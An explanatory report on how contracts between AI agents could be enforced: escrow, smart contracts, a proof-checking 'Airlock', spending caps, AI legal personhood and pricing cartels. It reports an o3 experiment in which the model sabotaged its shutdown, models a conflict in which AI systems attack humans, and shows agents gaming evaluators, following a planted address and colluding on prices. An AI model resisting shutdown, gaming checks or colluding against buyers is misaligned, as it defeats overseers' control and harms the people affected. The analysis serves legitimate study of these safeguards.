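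| Route | Assumptions | What the seller expects to pay | Is it more than the $250,000 saved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lawsuits | Each would cost a buyer $100 in fees and time, so nobody sues | $0 | No |
| Card disputes | One buyer in ten complains and wins, and each case costs the seller a $5 refund and a $15 fee | $200,000 | No |
| Class action | One case covers every buyer and has a 60% chance of winning back the full price | $300,000 | Yes |
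| AI arbitrator | Buyers' agents file 80,000 claims automatically and win 90% of them | $360,000 | Yes |

The class action works because one case can settle for all the buyers whether the checks were genuine. It does more to deter the seller than to compensate the buyers. If the lawyers took a third, each buyer would get $3.33, before deducting the cost of sending 100,000 payments. Automatic claims would pay more to the buyers who made them, but only if deciding each claim cost much less than $5.

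An American judge will certify a class action for damages only if the questions the buyers share outweigh those that differ between them. Standard terms help because one document can govern millions of purchases, and if the seller published the document's fingerprint, every buyer's record would contain the same one. If the agents had negotiated separately, there could be 100,000 slightly different contracts. Cheap purchases may also have the poorest records. In the protocol's worked example, the buyer accepts Level 1 for a single purchase under $10, so it would have only its own saved copy of the terms.

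The seller can also write its terms to prevent a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over a charge of about $30 on a phone advertised as free, the US Supreme Court enforced a clause that required customers to arbitrate individually. It enforced a similar clause against businesses in *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), although proving any one claim would have cost more than the claim was worth. A reliable record of the terms would help the seller by proving that every buyer's agent had accepted the clause. Buyers could tell their agents to reject such clauses, as the buyer in the Level 4 example rejects any form of arbitration not on its list. A few careful buyers would make little difference, but a widely used shopping agent with that setting might persuade sellers to drop the clause.

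Buyers who can't sue as a group can still file individual claims together, which can be expensive for a company that agreed to pay the arbitration fees. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate more than 5,000 couriers' claims separately, at a cost of about $9.5 million in fees. Arbitration bodies have since changed their fees and rules for mass filings, which reduces the pressure on companies. AI agents would make mass filings much easier to organise, including filings of thousands of false claims. A seller facing 100,000 demands for $5 may find it cheaper to pay them all than to work out which are genuine.

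Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* says that settling disputes after the fact is uneconomic for large numbers of small purchases. It suggests avoiding them by having a trusted program check, before or around the time of payment, whether the seller delivered what it promised.

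## Can software enforce the contract without a court?

Software can enforce a contract without a court if it controls something the parties would lose by cheating, such as money, and can tell whether they have performed. Controlling the money is fairly easy because the parties can hand it over before they start. Judging performance is much harder, especially when the contract concerns the quality of the work or events outside the computer.

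### Deposits and escrow

With a deposit, nobody has to collect money from the side that broke the contract, because a third party already has it. In the first section's example, a startup paid in advance for data, and the provider could save $500 by not sending it. Suppose the provider also has to leave a deposit, which the third party gives to the startup if the data doesn't arrive. If the third party always recognises a breach, any deposit above $500 makes delivery more profitable than cheating. If it recognises only 80% of breaches, the deposit has to exceed $625, since 80% of $625 is $500.

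A deposit also keeps out sellers that a fine can't deter. A seller with only $300 could sign a contract with a $2,000 fine and then default, but it couldn't put down a $625 deposit. However, a deposit large enough to deter cheating may not cover the damage. If the provider cheats anyway, the startup gets $625 in place of data worth $3,000.

With escrow, the startup instead gives its $2,000 payment to the third party, which passes it on only after delivery. The provider now earns $1,500 by delivering and nothing by cheating, so it doesn't need to leave a deposit. The startup can't keep the data and refuse to pay, because it has already given up the money. Escrow would also have prevented GPT-5.6 Sol's typical breach in ContractSim, which was withholding the last payment.

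*Quantifying Trust* (2026) applies escrow to AI agents. The customer locks up the fee before the work begins, the agent submits evidence that it has finished, and an evaluator either releases the fee or refunds the customer. Some agents already trade this way. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the Agent Commerce Protocol, in which one program holds the payments for every job, so an error in that program could affect every job at once. Customers pay in USDC, a dollar stablecoin. When a job succeeds, the program deducts fees for the platform and the evaluator and pays the rest to the provider.

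Escrow and deposits also tie up money. At an interest rate of 10% a year, locking up $2,000 for a week costs just under $4. A provider that always has 1,000 week-long contracts open, each with a $625 deposit, would have $625,000 locked up. The interest comes to only $1.20 per contract, but the provider has to raise the $625,000 first. An honest newcomer with $50,000 could take on only 80 contracts at once.

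Accidents would cost honest providers more than the interest. A provider that failed 2.8% of the time, as ContractSim's honest scripted caterer did, would lose an average of $17.50 per contract in forfeited deposits. Insurance could spread that cost, and *Quantifying Trust* includes it as an option, but the insurer then has to work out which agents are reliable.

### Joining code to legal text

A smart contract is a program that carries out the terms of an agreement. The computer scientist Nick Szabo coined the term in 1994. Most smart contracts now run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together and no single operator controls. Dhanoa uses the term more broadly, for any agreement that software forms or carries out automatically, including high-frequency share trading.

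*The Agent Economy* (2026) claims that a single program, called a smart contract, can serve as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court. In its example, one agent hires another to perform a computation and deposits the payment in a smart contract. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, and the program checks the proof and pays. The paper argues that agents need such a system because nobody can sue them, though a client can still sue the company that uses the agent. The example also depends on a task whose result a program can check, whereas no cryptographic proof can show that a file of retail prices is accurate.

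In 1996 Ian Grigg introduced the Ricardian contract as part of a payment system called Ricardo. It joins legal text that a judge can consult to data that a program can read and follow. Dhanoa explains how the text and code relate using the legal scholar J.G. Allen's idea of a contract as a stack of layers. A paper contract consists of the negotiations, the written text and the legal rules for interpreting it. A smart contract adds code, which may replace some or all of the text, but the legal rules still apply. A program that releases $2,000 therefore doesn't settle who was entitled to the money. The parties also need to decide whether the text or the code prevails if the two conflict.

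### The logo contract of June 2026

On 18 June 2026 the companies ClawBank and Shodai announced what they called the first Ricardian contract signed by AI agents. ClawBank sets up companies, bank accounts and digital wallets for agents. Shodai's software represents an agreement as a set of stages, with rules for moving between them.

Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai Say Two AI Agents Have Signed the First Ricardian* reports the companies' account, in which ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, told the agents to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. The agents chose to trade a logo and negotiated the scope, price, deadline and acceptance terms. They then signed through an ordinary e-signature service and linked the signed document to a Shodai smart contract with a single milestone.

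If this account is accurate, agents can negotiate a small deal and connect its legal text to working code with very little human help. But the deal hardly tested enforcement. According to a promotional article, *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*, both agents belonged to ClawBank, so neither had much reason to cheat. Neither article mentions a breach or a dispute. The smart contract paid automatically once the milestone was accepted, but a person or a program still had to judge whether the logo was good enough.

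The companies also present the agents as the parties. If Stern and Greenwood are right about the legal status of software, a court would more likely treat the companies in whose names the agents signed as the parties. Even the promotional article says that nobody knows which court would hear a dispute between agents incorporated in different places, or which of an agent's logs would count as evidence.

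### A proof before every action

Escrow controls the payment but not what the agent does while it works. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi, October 2026) proposes a system that controls both. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which checks a proof before it allows any action (see the first section) and then carries out the action for the agent.

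In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency's agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The two sides agree beforehand on an AI model and a prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee, which is separate from the travel budget.

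| What the agency's agent tries to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Rejected | The hotel has no rating yet |
| Have the Belvedere rated, then ask again for a better rating | 5 both times | The Airlock keeps the first rating |
| Have the Hotel Aurora rated, then book it for €900 | Accepted | Its rating is 8, and the total is within budget |
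| Send the passport to an address from an email | Rejected | The address is not the consulate's |
| Collect the €300 while the visa is pending | Rejected | The job is not finished |
| Collect the €300 with three nights booked and the visa granted | Paid | The agent can prove that the job is finished |

The family doesn't have to approve the final payment, so it can't withhold the fee once the agency has done the work. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the €300.

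The Airlock doesn't need to notice that the agent wants a commission or that the email is a trick. It only asks whether the action could break the contract. Let C(s) mean that the situation s satisfies the contract, and let D(a, s, s′) mean that action a, starting in s, could lead to s′. The agent has to prove that

if C(s) and D(a, s, s′), then C(s′)

for every s that fits what the agent can see and every s′ that could follow, including while the action is still under way. It must also prove that the description D covers the action at all. Otherwise an action with no described effects would pass automatically.

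Suppose the agent has committed €900 and is considering a room that costs €1,080, with a possible fee of up to €30. The total could reach €2,010, so the agent can't prove that it will stay within the €2,000 limit, even if the hotel hardly ever charges the fee. It has to find a cheaper room. But the agent can divide the €2,000 in any way, because the family never had to set a limit for each night. The proof also has to allow for a limited delay, because prices and bookings may change while the agent is working on it.

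The agent has to find the proof, which is the difficult part, and can use another AI model to help. A much simpler program can check the proof. The proofs in the travel example mostly involve adding up costs and comparing short lists, though other contracts could require much more.

The researchers prove that the contract's conditions hold from its start until it closes, whatever agent is inside the Airlock. The Airlock pays the fee only if the agent has completed the job. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock begins either the payment or the procedure for ending the contract by then. The researchers checked the formal results with Lean, a program for verifying proofs. These results don't guarantee that the family gets its trip, since an agent that can't find a suitable hotel may do nothing until the deadline.

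The two sides no longer have to trust each other's agents, but the guarantee depends on other assumptions. The proof checker must be sound, and the Airlock must run the agreed software, which both sides can verify before signing. The tool descriptions must cover everything the tools might do, the Airlock's records must match the world, and the written conditions must protect what the parties care about. The agent must also be isolated, meaning it can affect the outside world and the Airlock's records only through actions the Airlock carries out for it. The parties can then check the tools once and rely on the result for any agent.

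So far the method covers one agent under one contract. The researchers leave shared resources and subcontracts to a second paper and have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* instead addresses the case where several agents can't inspect one another and might each defect for fear that the others will. All of them make their commitments through a Lean-checked program, so the remedy depends on everyone agreeing to use it.

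### Stopping an agent that spends too much

A simpler kind of software lets an agent act and stops it when it has used up its allowance. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a case in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper's contracts cap an agent's use of resources such as tokens (the units of text a language model processes), web searches, time and money. After each action, a monitor adds up what the agent has used and halts it if it has reached a limit.

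The monitor can't stop an agent from going over its limit during a single action, because the model's provider reports the full number of tokens only at the end. An agent with a $5 limit that has spent $4.90 could make one more call for 60 cents and finish at $5.50. In one test, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* would require the agent to prove, before making a call, that the call couldn't take it over the limit.

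Ye and Tan also require that the budgets an agent gives its sub-agents never add up to more than its own. This stops an agent from multiplying its spending limit by creating sub-agents, as in the previous section's example.

In a test on 70 programming problems, agents with contracts used 90% fewer tokens than agents without them. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison doesn't show how much the monitor contributed, because the agents with contracts also knew their budgets and could make at most three attempts instead of six.

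These contracts are closer to spending limits than to agreements between two businesses. They protect a principal from its own agent's waste, but they don't compensate a counterparty if the agent stops halfway through a job.

### Facts outside the computer

A program can check a digital signature itself, but it has to rely on reports for most facts about the world. A hotel's confirmation proves only that the hotel issued it. If the hotel later gives the room to someone else, the confirmation is still genuine, and a contract that pays on confirmation has worked as written.

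One safeguard is to use several independent reporters, each of which leaves a deposit that it loses if it lies. The deposits have to grow with the payment they protect. Suppose a majority of five reporters decides whether to release $50,000, and each has deposited $1,000. If the reporters care only about money, a seller that has delivered nothing could bribe three of them for a little over $3,000. To make the bribe cost more than $50,000, each reporter would have to deposit about $16,700, so the five would tie up more than $83,000 to protect one payment.

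It is often cheaper to tie payment to an event that the other side has little reason to misreport, or to change who bears the risk. The family's contract could pay the hotel only after the guests have checked out. The hotel would then lose money if it gave the room to someone else, though it might want a deposit from the family.

### Wrongly written terms

Dhanoa describes a programmer whose spouse asks for a loaf of bread and adds, "If they have eggs, pick up a dozen." The programmer comes home with thirteen loaves. A program would make the same mistake, and automatic enforcement would pay for all thirteen. In the travel example, a badly written contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. Every booking could then pass the Airlock's check and still leave the family with a useless trip.

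*Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests using AI agents to draft the formal terms and explain them in ordinary language. The agents would also search for outcomes that satisfy the terms but nobody would want, such as a hotel booked for the week after the flight home. This could work well for routine purchases, because many people can use the same template and correct its mistakes. It is less reassuring when two companies negotiate their own terms, since one may propose a clause that is consistent but favors it in a way the other doesn't expect.

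A Ricardian contract offers a second safeguard because its legal text can show what the parties meant. English and American courts can correct a document that fails to record what both sides agreed, but the program may already have paid before a court does so.

### The DAO and errors that are hard to reverse

The best-known failure of a smart contract happened in 2016 to The DAO, an investment fund whose rules were programs on the Ethereum blockchain. According to Dhanoa, it raised more than $160 million from over 10,000 people and held about 15% of all ether, the blockchain's currency. One of its creators announced a flaw in the code and a fix, and assured investors their money was safe. Less than a week later, an attacker used the flaw to drain the fund. Crypto Valley Journal puts the loss at about 3.6 million ether, worth $50 million to $70 million at the time.

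No authority could simply return the money, because a blockchain treats a completed transaction as final even if it results from an attack (Fortune, 2016). But the DAO's rules included a waiting period, which gave other people time to respond. Volunteers used the same flaw to move about 8.1 million ether out of the attacker's reach (BitMEX, *Revisiting “The DAO”*). On 20 July most of the network switched to a new version of the ledger, which reversed the losses and made about 12 million ether available for refunds.

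About 10% of the community rejected the change and kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the money. According to Fortune, some critics objected that influential supporters of the change had invested in the DAO and stood to benefit.

*Note claiming to be from DAO cryptocurrency hacker says stolen $53 million* (Dissent, 2016) describes a note in which someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the money was legally his. The note may not have been genuine, but its argument is hard to answer if the code is the whole contract, since the program paid out as its code allowed. Legal text describing the fund's purpose would have given a judge good grounds to reject that argument.

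An ordinary buyer has little hope of a similar rescue. The network rewrote its ledger for a fund that held 15% of its currency, and it would not do so for a startup that had lost $2,000. Smaller users need protection built in before they pay, such as a limit on each payment or a delay before it becomes final. They can also use an account that needs two of three digital signatures to release money, with one key each for the buyer, the seller and an arbitrator. The buyer and seller can release the money themselves if they agree, and otherwise the arbitrator sides with one of them. These precautions slow payment and require some trust in people, which smart contracts were supposed to make unnecessary.

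### Work that needs judgement

No formula can determine whether a logo is attractive or a market report is careful. The parties can appoint an evaluator, which may be a person or an AI model, and make payment depend on its verdict. The evaluator doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it approves good work with probability a and poor work with probability b. The startup has put $2,000 in escrow, good data costs the provider $500 to prepare, and worthless data costs nothing. Honest work earns the provider $2,000a − $500 on average, and cheating earns $2,000b. Honesty pays better if

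a − b > 500/2,000,

so the evaluator needs to approve good work only 25 percentage points more often than poor work. A fairly crude evaluator could manage that. But if good data cost $1,800 to prepare, the gap would have to exceed 90 points. Even an honest provider would only break even on average if the evaluator approved 90% of good work. Escrow with an imperfect evaluator therefore suits sales with generous margins, which competition between sellers tends to reduce.

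The provider also mustn't be able to keep submitting work until the evaluator approves it. If the evaluator approves poor work 30% of the time and judges each attempt independently, a provider that submits poor work five times has an 83% chance of getting paid. The Airlock prevents this by keeping the first rating. A hotel could still write its description to appeal to the model that rates it, so *Proof-Carrying Contracts* recommends testing evaluators on misleading examples and specifying in advance what evidence they receive.

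### What courts are still needed for

Escrow can pay out only the money deposited in it. If the brewery in the earlier example got back the $5,000 it paid for its valves, it would still have $60,000 worth of ruined beer, and few manufacturers would lock up $60,000 for every order. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), an experimental draft standard, argues that existing specifications let agents identify themselves and move money but make nobody financially answerable for undelivered work. The draft would require every contract between agents to include signed liability terms, which would also extend to subcontractors. Somebody would still have to make a company pay any liability that exceeds its deposit.

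Courts also apply rules that an escrow program usually doesn't check. A seller may have obtained the contract by deceit, or an English court may decide that a forfeited deposit was a penalty. Even if nobody can reverse the transfer, a court can order the recipient to repay the money from its other assets. The holder of the escrow might also go bankrupt, so the parties should make sure that the money in it doesn't belong to the holder. The customer in *Quoine v B2C2* could not show that the exchange held its bitcoin on trust.

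*Proof-Carrying Contracts* also allows for legal claims. It recommends that, before signing, the parties record who is responsible for each thing they have to trust. If a payment company promised never to charge more than the authorised amount and then did, the family would know whom to pursue.

Escrow software also changes who has to go to court. A startup that pays first has to sue if the data is bad, but with escrow the evaluator decides whether it is, and whoever disagrees has to sue. Few people would do that over $300, so the evaluator's decision on a small contract will usually be final, even where the law would let a court overturn it. The parties therefore need to know who chose the evaluator and who pays it.

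## Could an AI agent itself sue or be sued?

An AI agent can't sue or be sued under current US law because it is not a legal person. Companies can own property, make contracts and go to court in their own names, but according to Mondaq, no federal statute, state law or commercial code treats AI systems as independent legal actors. If an agent breaks a contract, the injured party has to find a person or company behind it to sue.

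Some scholars would give AI agents a limited legal status of their own. A counterparty could then claim against the agent's own money, and the agent could sue a customer for not paying. Several US states have passed laws to prevent this.

### State laws against AI personhood

Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, count bills against AI personhood in 12 states since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs. Idaho's law came before ChatGPT and also covers animals and the natural environment, which were the main concern at the time. The newer bills are mostly about AI. A bill before the Ohio General Assembly would deny AI systems "any form of legal personhood" and declare them nonsentient. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without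 an Exit* (2026).

These laws change little for now, since AI systems had no legal rights to lose. They mainly affect judges, who develop much of American law case by case and might otherwise have recognised an AI system as a party. A later legislature can repeal the laws, so The Regulatory Review's objection that they settle the question permanently is too strong, but Alexander and Caviola fairly point out that repeal is often difficult.

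Alexander and Caviola note that the laws don't address whether an AI system can run a company, which is already a legal person. Tennessee even has a separate statute, like Wyoming's, that recognises organisations governed by an algorithm.

### The argument from trade

Kolt expects advanced AI agents to become "consumers of law" that license patents, sign confidentiality agreements and go to court when the other side breaks them. An agent can do much of this in its principal's name if the principal shares its goal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people would be safer if future AI systems whose goals conflict with their owners' could make contracts, own property and sue over wrongful harm.

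They model humans and AI systems as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes switching an AI system off or retraining it. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

The model depends on the order of the numbers, not their exact values. That order rests on four assumptions: a successful attacker gains resources, fighting destroys some of them, attacking is better than having to defend, and a fight between two attackers is the most destructive. The model applies only to AI systems of roughly human ability. Salib and Goldstein consider present systems too weak, because their owners can switch them off, and a far stronger system might have nothing to fear from people.

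Threatening to punish the AI system doesn't help, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only with some payoffs. Suppose that under this right, an AI system that obeys gets 1,500 points and its human owners get 3,500. The system then prefers obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000, and the humans prefer this outcome to leaving the system alone, which would get them 3,000. But if a lone attacker gets only 3,999, the two sides have too little to divide. The AI system still needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves the humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because it leaves them with less.

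A contract not to attack wouldn't work, because an attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose ordinary trade, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model of a sale, honest trade gives each side 3 points. Without a court, a cheat gets 5 and its victim nothing, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If a court enforces the contract, the cheat and its victim each get 2, so both sides prefer to keep the contract.

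Each side earns three points per trade, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each has 5,001 points, more than it could have gained by attacking. Present law obstructs this trade because customers don't have to pay an AI system, and its owner can take whatever it earns. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AI systems to have property rights and protection from deliberate harm as well as the right to contract.

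### Patience, trust and working courts

The argument depends on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein ignore this at first, then suggest that accounting for it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade counts δ times as much as the one before, trading for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At a δ of 0.99, it is worth just 300. To meet that threshold of 0.9994, two sides that trade daily must value a reward next year at about 80% of the same reward today, and two sides that trade monthly must value it at more than 99%.

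Each side also has to trust the other to choose trade, because attacking is still the best reply to an attack. Suppose endless trade is worth 6,000 to each side. Choosing trade brings 6,000 if the other side trades and nothing if it attacks, while attacking brings 5,000 if the other side trades and 1,000 if it attacks. Trade is then the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to trade. If endless trade is worth 14,000, that threshold falls to 10%. Contract rights therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it, and they help most when the gains from trade are very large.

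The courts have to be fairly reliable too. With these payoffs, honesty is the better strategy only if a cheated partner has more than a two-thirds chance of compensation, which is higher than any of the debt-recovery rates given earlier.

Finally, people must still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI system that is better than people at every task might still hire them, because it could spend its own time on more valuable work. They concede that their argument fails if human work becomes worthless to AI systems.

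None of this is much of a reason to give today's shopping agents legal rights, because their principals can already make enforceable contracts and usually want the agent to succeed. Alexander and Caviola, who oppose the bans, also think today's language models probably shouldn't be legal persons.

### Which copy is the defendant?

If an AI agent could be sued, the claimant would have to say which agent it was suing. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder in 2030 who lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself. Some consult a service that runs on another company's model, while a group of small Qwen agents tests the routers nearby. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and the logs show that a version of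 Claude nobody recognises approved the connection.

A court could treat all copies of an AI agent as one defendant, or each copy as a separate one. Arbel and colleagues think this should depend on whether the copies share goals. They explain why with an example in which people punish Anna whenever her identical twin, Betty, does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, the punishment doesn't deter her. If the twins are content as long as either of them prospers, Anna will happily confess to Betty's wrongs and give Betty her money before a court can take it, so the court has to treat the two as one.

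Nobody can reliably tell which kind of twins two copies of a model resemble. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that the machine held their only copy. Some models may therefore behave as if they survive when another copy does, but the evidence is thin and the models are old.

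Arbel and colleagues would avoid the problem by creating an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Anything done with the company's digital key would count as the company's act, whichever copy of the AI used it. The AI system in charge could give its helpers narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A customer would sue the company and wouldn't need to know how many agents had worked on the order.

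This also partly answers the earlier doubt about whether sanctions affect an AI agent. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so even if it feels no fear, it has a reason to avoid damages that would use them up and to choose its helpers carefully. Arbel and colleagues expect companies that choose badly to run out of money and disappear, leaving the better-run ones. But a company that fails this way may leave its customers unpaid.

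### Minimum capital and compulsory insurance

A common objection to AI personhood is that companies would use it to escape responsibility. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports this concern among both lawmakers and lawyers. A company could put an agent in charge of risky contracts, give it almost no money and let it take the blame. The A-corp is open to this objection because its owners would normally have limited liability, meaning they could lose their investment but not their other property.

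Arbel and colleagues reply that limited liability would encourage people to register their agents, and that it has exceptions. Courts can make owners pay if they gave the company too little money for its business, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. An owner who directs the agent to do something wrong is also personally liable. But the customer has to prove that an exception applies, and few would hire a lawyer to do that for a $2,000 refund.

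The law could instead require each AI-run company to hold a minimum amount of capital. Suppose a company with $50,000 sells 1,000 data files a year for $2,000 each. If 2% of the files are faulty, it owes $40,000 in refunds and can pay in full. But if a software error ruins every file, it owes $2 million and can pay only 2.5% of that. Because copies of an agent tend to make the same mistake, a minimum based on the usual failure rate would be far too low.

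Compulsory insurance handles rare, large losses better. If an error of this size happens once in a hundred years, covering it would cost at least $20,000 a year, or $20 a file. An insurer would also charge more for an unreliable agent or refuse to cover it, which would give the owner a reason to choose a reliable one before anything goes wrong.

However, ordinary liability insurance often excludes a simple failure to perform a contract. A performance bond, in which another firm promises to pay if the seller doesn't deliver, would suit these sales better. The firm that issues the bond usually requires the owner to reimburse it for any payout. This is good for customers, but the owner would lose much of the benefit of limited liability, which is one of the main reasons to form an A-corp.

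One objection to giving agents legal status is that it brings rights as well as debts, and neither capital nor insurance solves that problem. An agent that can own property could become rich and powerful, and a company could create millions of agents. Alexander and Caviola suggest banning particular rights, such as voting or holding a bank account, and leaving other kinds of legal status open. But a ban on bank accounts would make it harder to collect damages unless someone else held the agent's money.

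### Companies run by software

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that AI systems could already get most of the powers of a legal person through American company law. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose members can decide almost freely how to run it. A founder sets up an LLC and writes into its operating agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides. The founder then transfers the program to the company and resigns, leaving an LLC with no members. The company is a party to any contract the program makes, and it can sue and be sued. An ordinary Delaware corporation wouldn't work, because its directors must be human.

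The last step is the most doubtful. A Delaware LLC with no members must normally close unless a representative of the last member acts to continue it, usually within 90 days. Bayern relied on the fact that some states let founders change such rules in the operating agreement, but a judge might refuse to read a statute about members as permitting a company without any. The route is much safer if the founder stays on as a member and follows the program's decisions, which also gives customers a person to look for.

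Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, argued that the law should ban algorithms from running businesses. He thought companies run this way would be useful mostly for crime and could move to whichever place regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that a country can require these companies to register before they buy computing power or sell to its residents. Registration would control companies that want to trade openly, but would do less about those that deal only with each other.

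Delaware may soon test a version of this idea. In June 2026 a state committee proposed letting AI agents run companies under temporarily relaxed rules (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) then presented the plan to the public in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. An AIC, or artificial intelligence company, would have one human or corporate member. Jenkins (2026) expects the bill to reach the legislature in 2027 and asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of such a company from liability. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay founded Norm Ai, which is helping to draft the law. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the plan was therefore written by the official who would run the system and the founder of the firm building it.

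One of the draft's terms could make contracts harder to enforce. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, by The Innovation Attorney, says an agent's contract would bind the AIC only if the agent's compliance system can prove that the agent acted within its authority. A supplier could then lose its claim because the buyer's software kept poor records. The A-corp proposal puts this risk on the company, which is fairer because the company chooses the software. If Delaware keeps this term, suppliers should ask for the proof before they ship.

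Argentina's government has sent its Congress a bill to create "non-human corporations", which could sign contracts and hold assets without any shareholders. Critics fear "programmed impunity", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal status would give AI agents access to financial and political systems, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. However, a human would still be liable for the company's debts, as The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) notes. Customers could sue that person, who might have very little money.

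### When the owner disappears

An agent's legal status matters most when nobody is running it any more. Suppose a woman lets an agent sell sales forecasts to small businesses, and it keeps the takings, $50,000 in stablecoins, in a digital wallet. A bakery pays $8,000 for a year of forecasts. The woman then dies owing lenders $160,000, and the agent stops sending the forecasts. The table shows what the bakery would recover, ignoring legal costs and assuming that creditors with equal rights share the available money in proportion to their claims.

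| What the owner left | Total owed to customers | The bakery recovers if the agent has no legal status | The bakery recovers if the agent or its company is a legal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wallet | $40,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| The wallet and a $500,000 house | $100,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

Legal status for the agent helps customers whose seller was in debt but hurts those whose seller was rich. Without it, the wallet belongs to the woman's estate. In the first case, her customers and lenders claim a total of $200,000 and share $50,000, so each gets a quarter of what it is owed. If the money belongs to the agent or its company, only the customers have a claim on it, and they are paid in full. In the second case, the estate can pay everyone if the agent has no legal status. If it does, limited liability keeps the customers from claiming the house, so they share the $50,000 in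 the wallet and get half of what they are owed.

If nobody knows who the owner was, the bakery may have no defendant. English judges have let victims of cryptocurrency theft sue "persons unknown", and some stablecoin issuers can freeze a wallet, so the claim might not be hopeless. Suing a registered company would be much simpler. But if the wallet held bitcoin and only the agent had the key, the bakery might not get any money even if it won a judgment against the agent. An outside custodian who had to obey the court would help the bakery more than the agent's legal status would.

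The agent may also have claims of its own. Suppose a restaurant owes $6,000 for forecasts it has received. Without legal status, the agent can't sue, so the restaurant keeps the money unless someone takes charge of the estate and finds the debt. A company could sue, though it would normally need a human lawyer.

If the agent has no legal status, the sales it makes after the woman's death are the hardest to enforce. Under the traditional American rule, an offer lapses when the person making it dies. A customer who buys a forecast from the agent a week later may therefore have no other party to the contract. If a company made the offer, the contract would bind the company as usual.

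The woman could have avoided most of these problems by setting up an ordinary LLC and letting the agent run it. Her share would have passed to her heirs, who could then have sued the restaurant or closed the business. If the agent itself were a legal person, the only difference would be that it could keep its money and go on trading with no owner to stop it. In the table's first case, the agent would keep the $10,000 left over after the customers have been paid, whereas with an LLC that money would go to the woman's estate and then to her lenders.

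## Which agreements between AI agents should not be enforced?

Courts should not enforce an agreement that benefits its signatories mainly by harming other people. The best-known kind is an agreement between sellers to keep prices high, which courts already refuse to enforce. Courts also refuse to hold consumers to some unfair terms. AI agents complicate both rules, because software can collect a penalty that no judge would order, and a consumer's agent may accept terms the consumer never sees.

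### A fine for charging less

Suppose two companies sell the same weather data, which costs nothing to copy, and each has an agent that can charge $20 or $10. Each company has 100 regular customers who will pay either price. Another 400 buyers go to whichever company charges less, or split evenly if the prices match. Half of these 400 value the data at $16 on average and won't pay $20. The agents sign a contract under which a company that charges $10 owes the other company $1,500.

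| Prices | Sellers' profits without the contract | Sellers' profits with the contract | Buyers' loss, compared with paying $10 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $20 | $4,000, $4,000 | $4,000, $4,000 | $5,200 |
| The first charges $20, the second $10 | $2,000, $5,000 | $3,500, $3,500 | $1,000 |
| Both charge $10 | $3,000, $3,000 | $3,000, $3,000 | $0 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma from the second section, with each payoff multiplied by $1,000 and then raised by $5,000. Without the contract, an agent earns $1,000 more by charging $10 than by charging $20, whatever the other does, but with the contract it earns $500 more by charging $20. Cooperating here means charging the high price, so the contract that secures cooperation is a cartel agreement.

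This counts as a success under the theorem on formal contracts, which is based only on the agents' total reward, because the sellers' total rises from $6,000 to $8,000. The buyers aren't agents in the game, so their losses don't count. The 400 who still buy pay an extra $4,000 in total, and the 200 who stop buying lose $1,200 in benefit. If the buyers could sign too, they could pay the sellers $2,000 to keep the price at $10 and still be $3,200 better off, but 600 buyers rarely negotiate as a group.

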